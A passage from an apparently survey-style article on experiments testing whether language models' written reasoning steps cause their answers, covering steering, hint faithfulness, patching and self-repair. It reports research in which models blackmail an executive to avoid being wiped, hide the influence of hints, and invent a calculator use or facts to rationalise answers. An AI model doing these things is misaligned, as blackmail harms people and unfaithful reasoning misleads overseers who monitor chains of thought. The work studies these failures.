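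They measured this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two benchmarks differed less. Because the score compares only rates of increase, it would also be zero if the probe's accuracy stayed above the monitor's by a large, constant amount.

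In one performative case, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A confident early answer can still change during later reasoning. On a question about the output of some Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

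Such changes of direction in the text usually accompanied real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These chains had less than half as many instances of backtracking, sudden realisation and reconsideration per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether the written change came before or after the shift in the probe.

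They also used the probe to stop DeepSeek-R1 early. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that models often move from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. The steps after that point left the answer's probability unchanged. But the steps before it may have produced the answer, so this result doesn't show that the models had the answer before they began reasoning.

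### An early answer can still change

Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly on each task and edited the model's reasoning chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They take this as evidence that most answers did not depend on the chain.

When the supplied chain instead contained a mistake that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on anachronisms, a task with some of the clearest early signals. Gemma 2 9B also changed 52% of its sports answers when dots replaced the chain, although the probe's AUC on that task was 0.956. A probe can therefore predict an answer that still depends on the chain. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as held "defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn it.

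Dalton found the same with natural mistakes. On 10 problems, both versions of Olmo-3 in the experiment could answer correctly without reasoning, but one had reasoned its way to a wrong answer. Supplying that faulty chain led to the same wrong answer on all 10.

### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the early signal has any effect, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the hidden states at one layer:

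h′(i, l) = h(i, l) + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They applied this at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had originally answered correctly. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length at right angles to w.

Steering along w changed more answers than steering along random vectors, the control, in every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because the random vectors disturbed them less. The control's flip rates often levelled off near 50%, as we would expect if the disturbance left the model guessing between two options. Strong steering also produced more unreadable answers, which the researchers left out of the flip rates.

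When steering led to a wrong answer, GPT-5-mini checked whether the chain contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from the chain. The paper highlights two types of failure. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One steered chain described Lionel Messi as a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

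A third type, in which the premises are false and the conclusion doesn't follow from them, was more common than the paper's emphasis suggests. In a random sample of 200 classified chains, 108 were of this type, compared with 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. When the judge classified the sample again, it gave 81.5% of the chains the same label. Incoherent chains became more frequent as steering grew stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from general damage to the model.

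Esakkiraja and colleagues built their vector in the same way, from the states just before the reasoning, and added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting, with 100 examples for each figure.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
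| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract reports changes in 7% to 79% of decisions, though some weaker settings changed as few as 3% in models that reasoned first. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. This is a stronger control than a random direction because the vector represents something another task depends on.

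Under steering, the chains often gave reasons for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user might mean the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two language models compared the steered and original responses. Among the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the two judges agreed on the category for 58, and they classified 53 of these as inventing unsupported facts or intentions. The judges were told which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to report rationalisation.

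Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Steering it had almost no more effect than the control, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on their chains of thought. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some parts of the network, which calls for a different steering technique. Steering may therefore have failed for technical reasons.

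### Why a changed answer does not show that the steps were bypassed

In these experiments, steering changed the chain as well as the answer. The early signal could have acted on the answer directly, or it could have led the model to write different steps, from which the new answer followed. Take the statement "Lionel Messi shot a free throw". With made-up numbers, the probability that the model calls it plausible might be:

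| | Original chain: Messi plays football | Steered chain: Messi plays basketball |
|---|---|---|
| No steering when answering | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Steering when answering | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Steering raises the probability by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in total. The direct effect, measured by steering the model while keeping the original chain, is only 0.05. The indirect effect, measured by keeping the steered chain but removing the steering, is 0.85. This model relies almost entirely on its chain, yet steering reverses its answer. The published experiments compare only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so they would give the same result for a model that ignored its chain.

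Cox and colleagues cite non-entailment, where the answer does not follow from the written reasoning, as evidence for a direct effect. If the model writes that limes are the cheapest and then denies it, the written premises cannot explain the change. But they were still adding the vector when the model produced its answer, so the vector may have pushed the model towards the word "no" without changing any earlier decision. They acknowledge this and leave a more restricted test to future work.

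The tool-calling results suggest that steering works partly through the reasoning chain. Steering induced a tool call in 62% of the When2Call cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but in only 29% when it did not. On BFCL, the figures were 53% and 27%. If the vector acted only on the decision, reasoning first should not double its effect. However, the effect may also be larger because a longer response gives the vector more tokens to act on.

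A more conclusive experiment would hold the chain fixed:

1. Let the model write its normal chain, and remove any closing sentence that states the answer.
2. Steer only the last token before the chain.
3. Supply the original chain word for word, without further steering, and measure the answer's probability.
4. Supply the chain written under steering to the unsteered model, and measure the probability again.
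5. Repeat both measurements with random and unrelated vectors.

If the answer changed in the third step of the experiment, the change could not have come from different words in the chain, so the early answer would have bypassed the text of the reasoning. Its effect could still pass through the hidden states at the chain's tokens, because those tokens attend to the steered position. If the answer did not change, the researchers would also need to show that steering this one token can change the answer when the model writes its own chain.

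No published study appears to have run this experiment on an early answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) comes close, because it steers the hidden states of one step inside a supplied chain. The steering direction controls whether the model uses that step, not which answer it favours. Steering one way could make a model follow an error it had ignored, and steering the other way could make it ignore an error it had followed.

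The closest parallel comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model's hidden states at the line break already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word for the next line. With the words before that last word held fixed, changing the planned word at the line break changed the probability of the last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole line, it also wrote different words leading up to the new ending. In 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. At least in verse, a plan can therefore affect the last word both directly and through the text in between.

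### Tracing a step back to a hint

A hint is easier to study than an answer fixed before the reasoning, because the experimenter can add the hint to the prompt or remove it. Lindsey and colleagues traced a hint's effect with attribution graphs, which map how parts of a prompt contribute to a particular output token.

To build a graph, the researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a network that approximates them using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The substitute model keeps the attention weights from the original run and includes error terms for whatever the features do not reproduce. The researchers then worked backwards from the chosen token, kept the strongest contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.

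They compared three calculations in which the model wrote out its reasoning:

- In the faithful example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it working out the square root of 64, as its chain claimed.
- In the invented example, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it did not have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.
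- In the backward example, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine.

The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. A reader who checked only the answer would have no reason to suspect that it came from the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the backward route in Claude itself by inhibiting groups of features. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8, and suppressing a group also weakened the groups that depended on it in the graph. They also changed the hint, a check that does not depend on the substitute model. In the cosine problem, the chain consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8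 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

The graph shows where the written 0.8 came from, but not whether the model used it to reach the final answer. The next step was to multiply 0.8 by 5, so the model may well have read the number from its own text. In that case, the written step would have helped cause the answer, even though it misleads the reader about how the model got 0.8.

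The method has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Since the substitute model misses some of the computation, the original model may have made a calculation that the graph doesn't show. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. And the researchers already suspected what they would find, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar chain would not. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to selected reasoning tokens to try to detect unfaithful chains.

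### Hints that act through the chain

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava have already tested hints while holding the chain fixed. They added hints that favoured a wrong or different option. For example, they claimed that a Stanford professor had chosen the option, put it in the prompt's metadata, or marked it with black squares. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the chain did not mention the hint.

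Let x be the question alone and x_h the question with the hint. The model writes chain c for the first and c_h for the second, and p_h is the probability of the hinted option. The two effects are:

direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

The researchers measured the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the original chain. They measured the indirect effect by removing the hint and supplying the chain that the model wrote when it had the hint. They calculated both effects for chains that did not mention the hint.

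With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted option was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the tasks in Llama 3 8B, but the direct effect was larger on two in Gemma 3 4B. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. The chains therefore carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

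Some of the indirect effect may come from copying. The researchers selected cases in which the model had switched to the hinted option. The chains in these cases may state that option near the end, and the model could then repeat it without using the earlier steps. Cutting each chain before its conclusion would help separate copying from use of the earlier steps. As in the steering design, the direct effect may also pass through the hidden states at the chain's tokens.

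The pattern did not always hold in larger models. The indirect effect was positive for a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B with all three hints. But in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, chains written under the metadata hint made the hinted option less likely.

Macar and colleagues traced how this influence builds up from sentence to sentence. They took chains that a hint had influenced without being mentioned, removed the hint, and had the model continue from progressively longer pieces of them. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the rise. Across their chains, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to go back.

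*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought rather than through a direct shortcut. A chain nudged by a hint could largely meet that condition without revealing the hint's influence, which complicates the division between chains that carry the reasoning and chains that are bypassed.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested the silent chains by replacing them with dots and by applying FUR. The dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black-square hint. The FUR results still need a control for answers that flip by chance. Even flips that weren't due to chance would show only that a stated fact mattered to the direct answer, not that the step carried the hint's influence.

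The researchers argue that many chains that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint also mentioned it. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the metadata and black-square hints, it barely rose. If every response had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The high figure is therefore possible even if most individual chains leave the hint out, and a mention in one response doesn't make another response more complete.

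Their automatic judge was also poor at detecting whether a chain mentioned the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the dots and FUR tests using only chains with no hint-related words.

### Finding the hint in the hidden states

Hidden states may represent a hint even when the chain omits it. Zaman and Srivastava converted the outputs of attention layers into words and found terms such as "professor" at tokens where the text contained no such words. These terms tended to appear near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however" and at the start of numbered steps. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to recover the hinted option from the hidden state at the end of chains that did not mention the hint. As in the arithmetic experiments, information that can be read from inside the network does not necessarily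 affect the answer.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested such states by patching them. They gave two models, Gemma 4 E4B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, real accounts of moral conflicts and asked whether the writer of each account was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for the DeepSeek model. A keyword search and manual check of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 from Gemma and 113 from the DeepSeek model acknowledged the suggestion.

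The researchers ran a finished response through the model twice, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without it. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the next-token probabilities came from the suggestion. They first trained a small network to edit the hidden states of one run so that its predictions matched those of the other. The most influential edits were often at the tokens of the question, and at line breaks, spaces and punctuation, which the researchers call filler tokens.

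They then tested these locations without the trained network, by copying the model's own states from one run to the other. The score is the share of the difference that the patch removes:

recovery = 1 − (remaining KL divergence / original KL divergence)

If the average divergence falls from 0.100 to 0.084, for example, recovery is 16%. Patching both the question and the filler tokens gave a recovery of 16.2% for the Gemma model and 19.3% for the DeepSeek model. Most of the effect came from the filler tokens in Gemma and from the question in DeepSeek. Patching equal numbers of random tokens recovered less, by a factor of roughly 2.3 to 8.1.

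The question came directly after the suggestion, so the question's tokens could attend to the suggestion and relay it to the response, much like the full stop after "86" in the Tesla example. The patched states also affected the wording. In one case, removing the suggestion's influence made the Gemma model more likely to say the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious".

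More than 80% of the difference remained after patching, so most of the suggestion's influence must have taken other routes or survived in duplicates of the same information. The random patches show that the chosen tokens matter more than others, but not that the states at those tokens carry this particular suggestion. Patching in states from a prompt with an unrelated extra sentence would help test that. The percentages also describe the whole response, including its wording, so a patch could recover 16% of the difference without changing any answers, or recover less and change many. Measuring the effect of the same patches only at the verdict token, with the reasoning text still fixed, would show how much of the suggestion's direct effect on the answer passes through these states.

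## Whether changes inside the network stay within its normal range

Researchers began changing weights, hidden states and attention partly because edited text may be off-distribution, or unlike what the model would normally write. For example, a model that knows Tesla's age would not write the number 79. A changed hidden state can also be off-distribution if it differs from anything the network normally produces.

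### Replacing a step with the model's own text

Macar and colleagues compared edited chains with chains that the model rewrote itself. In their main scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. Its inbox shows that an executive will wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and measured the importance of each sentence by resampling:

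1. They kept the chain up to the sentence and deleted the rest.
2. The model continued from there 100 times, each time through to a final response.
3. They selected the continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the deleted one. To judge this, they compared embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence, and required a similarity below the median.
4. They compared the final responses in these continuations with those that followed the original sentence. Responses fell into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and the score was the KL divergence between the two distributions.

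After a sentence is deleted, a model often returns to the same idea a few sentences later, which makes the deleted sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again wherever the idea reappeared and counted the rounds until it stayed away. They then recalculated the scores using only continuations without the idea. Sentences that formed a plan had relatively large effects. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the decision, although a reader might take them for the motive. Macar and colleagues add that resampling measures only text, so the model could still represent such a goal without writing it down.

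The researchers then tried to prevent blackmail, and whistleblowing in a related scenario, by inserting a sentence that expressed doubt, an ethical concern or a similar thought. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model or from a different reasoning chain by the same model. For comparison, they sampled sentences from the model at the point where the sentence would be inserted and kept those with the intended meaning. The hand-written and borrowed sentences mostly had effects close to zero. The sampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour.

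The results are less clear for the text immediately after each insertion. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but did not change its plan.

| Task | Hand-written: ignored / plan changed | Sampled: ignored / plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% / 64.7% | 11.4% / 67.4% |
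| Whistleblowing | 14.0% / 78.5% | 7.1% / 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% / 64.7% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences and the hand-written ones changed the immediate plan about equally often, so most of the difference in outcomes must have developed later or come from which plan the model switched to. In mathematics, the model ignored its own sentences more often than the hand-written ones. The evidence that hand edits understate a step's influence therefore applies mainly to decision-making.

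The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of naturalness. A language model's continuation depends only on the text so far, so the difference must come from the words, not from whether a person or the model wrote them. One sampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded directly to a guess about who might have a passcode. A general expression of doubt may have less effect because it is less specific, rather than because it is off-distribution. Choosing insertions to which the model assigned high probability did not eliminate the difference.

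Resampling takes a lot of computation. The average chain in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence requires 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the chain, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens, not counting any repeated rounds. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for offline analysis than for monitoring a model as it runs.

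Resampling also can't test a step that the model always writes. If a model gives Tesla's age as 86 in all 100 continuations, there is no alternative to compare. An experimenter who wants to know what the model would do with 84 has to put that number in the text or in the hidden states.

### Combining normal states into an abnormal one

Suppose a hidden state consists of only two numbers, x and y, and that in normal operation x² + y² is never more than 25. The states (4, 3) and (3, 4) are both normal. If an experimenter takes x from the first and y from the second, the result is (4, 4). Each number occurs in normal operation, but the network never produces them together, because 16 + 16 = 32, which is more than 25.

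This example follows an argument in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). They prove that swapping individual coordinates will eventually create an abnormal state unless every combination of the coordinates' normal values is normal. In two dimensions, this condition holds if the normal states fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, but not if they fill a disc.

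Copying a whole hidden state avoids mixing coordinates within one vector but still mixes states from two texts. In the Tesla example, the state copied from "86" may also encode that the age is Tesla's, and the network would not normally produce that state alongside states that encode a question about Edison.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods moved hidden states in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first added the difference between two average states, as in steering. The second rebuilt states with a sparse autoencoder. The third used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in a hidden state that represent a chosen variable and swaps only those.

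The researchers compared the altered states with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points has to move to match another. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural states. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. The researchers did not measure this distance for attention suppression or unlearning. They stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method's conclusions.

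### When an abnormal state gives a false confirmation

Divergence is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. Let ψ be the computation that follows the intervention and v the abnormal part of the change. Then v has no effect if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x

For example, if later layers respond only to whether x and y are positive, they produce the same output for (4, 4) and (4, 3). Grant and colleagues point out that whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the experiment is about that layer.

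The divergence is harmful if it activates part of the network that is normally silent. Add a unit to the two-number example with the output

u = max(0, x + y − 7.5)

For normal states, x + y never exceeds about 7.07, so the unit always outputs 0. At (4, 4), it outputs 0.5. Suppose this output favours "radon", and a researcher who believes x represents Tesla's age copies x from the Tesla run. The model answers "radon", which seems to confirm the hypothesis, but the answer came from a unit that is never active in normal operation.

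Grant and colleagues built a small network in which steering causes this error. It assigns a state to class A if the sum of three units is positive. They added the difference between the class averages to two class-B states, and the network then assigned both to class A. For one of them, the whole sum came from a unit that is inactive in every natural state. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states turned that unit off and returned the sum to zero. The network does not assign this mixture to class A, even though it is the midpoint between the two natural class-A states, so staying between natural states does not guarantee normal behaviour.

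Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both built their steering vectors from differences between averages. The constructed network shows that such vectors can activate silent units, but not that this happened in either group's experiments. Grant and colleagues did not find an example of this in a trained language model.

As a partial remedy, they added a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, the target is the average of natural states that already have the combination of values the swap should create. With ĥ for the altered state and c for this average, the penalty is:

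L = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the success rate of the swaps. On artificial data, training with a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the relevant directions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had success rates above 99%. The penalty also helped when the researchers applied the learned directions to classes outside the training data. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in success on these new classes.

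The penalty reportedly lowers the risk but does not rule out hidden pathways. It also requires natural examples of every intended combination, and it works only when the experimenter trains the swap, so it does not apply to ordinary patching and steering, which have no such training step. The arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues would suit the penalty, because the experimenter knows the value of every variable and can generate as many examples as needed. For a chain of thought about a moral conflict, it is much less clear which examples have the same variable values.

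A simpler precaution is to check each altered state before interpreting its effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of natural states and flags an altered state a if

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)) > 2

If natural states with 4,096 dimensions followed a normal distribution, their typical Mahalanobis distance from the mean would be about 64, the square root of 4,096, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly all of them. Researchers could instead set the limit using natural states that they did not use to calculate the mean and covariance.

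### When other parts compensate

Abnormal states can produce false positives, but experiments can also produce false negatives because of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. Kevin Wang and colleagues described backup attention heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*.

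On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Some later attention layers then contributed more to the original answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored most of the lost score.

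Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Part of it comes from normalization, which rescales the hidden state before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the hidden state smaller, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. With S for the scaling factor before the removal, S′ for the factor after it and D for the change in the head's direct contribution, the change in the answer's logit is:

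change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose the original logit is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling makes the drop more than a third smaller than the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a false negative, where removing parts that the model uses has little effect. GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changed the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group separately.

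To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much more removing a head matters once the main heads are gone. This measure ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, versus about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. The figure was about 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

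*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes this kind of dependence as an interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network. In the Tesla example, the network can reach "radon" through the written 86 or through memory. If the output is scored 1 when "radon" appears and 0 when it does not, corrupting the written number in the normal run has an effect of 0, while restoring it when both routes are corrupted has an effect of 1. The interaction is the difference, 0 − 1 = −1. The paper proves that the interaction's size is limited by how much the patched component and the rest of the network each differ between the two prompts, and by how sharply the output curves between them. When prompts differed by a single word, corrupting and restoring ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as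 0.10. Similar prompts therefore make patching results easier to interpret, and probably also keep the patched network closer to its normal range.

Changing several parts at once can reveal an interaction that patching one part at a time may miss. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show why in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* When an experimenter changes an early component, a later one recalculates its output, so the experiment never reaches most combinations of the two. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they looked for was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both components. But combinations that the network does not reach by itself are more likely to be abnormal, so patching both can reduce the risk of a false negative while increasing the risk of a false positive.

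Interactions are sometimes small. Kadu and colleagues changed an earlier head in the same circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, and in the median run, a later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that components switch on after a removal. They studied the neurons that four models mainly use to judge statements as true or false. During normal operation, some later components already counteracted these neurons' signal in proportion to its strength. When the researchers weakened the signal, the counteraction weakened too, which looks like new support for the answer. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved this way. The evidence comes from one task and one answer token, so it does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

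Their work also shows that deleting a signal can push a neuron outside its normal range. They place every intervention on a scale where +1 is the normal activation and −1 is the activation for the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 2, removes the distinction and counts as 0 on the scale. Setting the activation to zero, a standard way to delete a neuron, counts as −2. That is well past the neuron's value for the false statement, so the network may respond differently than it would to a missing signal.

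All these experiments removed parts of a network, not reasoning steps. But a step's content can also have backups. In Liang and Pan's model, any of four positions could supply the intermediate value.

### Comparing the five tests

The table compares the main ways of testing a reasoning step.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Could the altered state occur naturally? | What a positive result shows | What a null result leaves open |
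|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Weights | The question, with no chain in the prompt | Unlikely, because the weights differ from those of the original model | The direct answer depended on something the training removed | The fact survived, another fact supports the answer, or the model would have used the written step |
| Patching | Hidden states at chosen positions and layers | The weights and the supplied text | A whole copied state can, but often not in its new surroundings | The copied states can change the answer in this context | Another route carries the value, or later tokens had already picked it up |
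| Attention suppression | Links from later tokens to the step | The weights and the text | No, because the model can normally attend to all earlier text | Later predictions depend on access to the step | Later text repeats the content |
| Steering | Hidden states, along a chosen direction | The weights and the prompt, but usually not the chain | Perhaps at low strength, less likely at high strength | The direction can influence the answer, directly or through the chain | The direction, layer or strength was wrong |
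| Resampling | The step and all later text | The weights, the question and the earlier text | Yes, though the new text may be rare | Writing the step affects what the model goes on to write and answer | The idea returned, other steps led to the same answer, or the model never wrote an alternative |

Only resampling stays within the model's normal range by design, but it can't isolate a step's direct influence on the answer. Patching and attention suppression can hold the later steps fixed, but they put the network in a less natural state.

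Each test needs a control that causes a similar disturbance without changing the content of interest. For unlearning, the control is unlearning an unrelated sentence, ideally one that changes the weights by the same amount. For attention suppression, it is blocking attention to a passage irrelevant to the answer, of the same length and at a similar distance. For steering, it is adding a vector of the same magnitude that represents something else. The experimenter should also test the steered model's answer with the original chain in place.

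Patching needs a control that uses states from a text with an unrelated change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states. Another useful control is a state with the same value from a different text. In the Tesla example, this could be the state at "86" in a sentence about another person who died at that age. If this patch leaves "radon" unchanged and a patch from "84" changes it to "polonium", the change is unlikely to come only from the disturbance that patching causes.

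Resampling needs a baseline because two batches of 100 continuations from the same point will differ slightly by chance. Comparing two such batches shows how large the score can be when nothing has changed.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to control for chance. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise to every token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The researchers inferred noise consistent with an observed text, then reused it to generate the text that an altered model would have written with the same random draws. They found that steering and edits to stored knowledge also changed completions unrelated to their targets. The same comparison could reveal side effects in tests of reasoning steps. However, its results depend on the choice of noise model, because models that give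 the same token probabilities can produce different altered texts.
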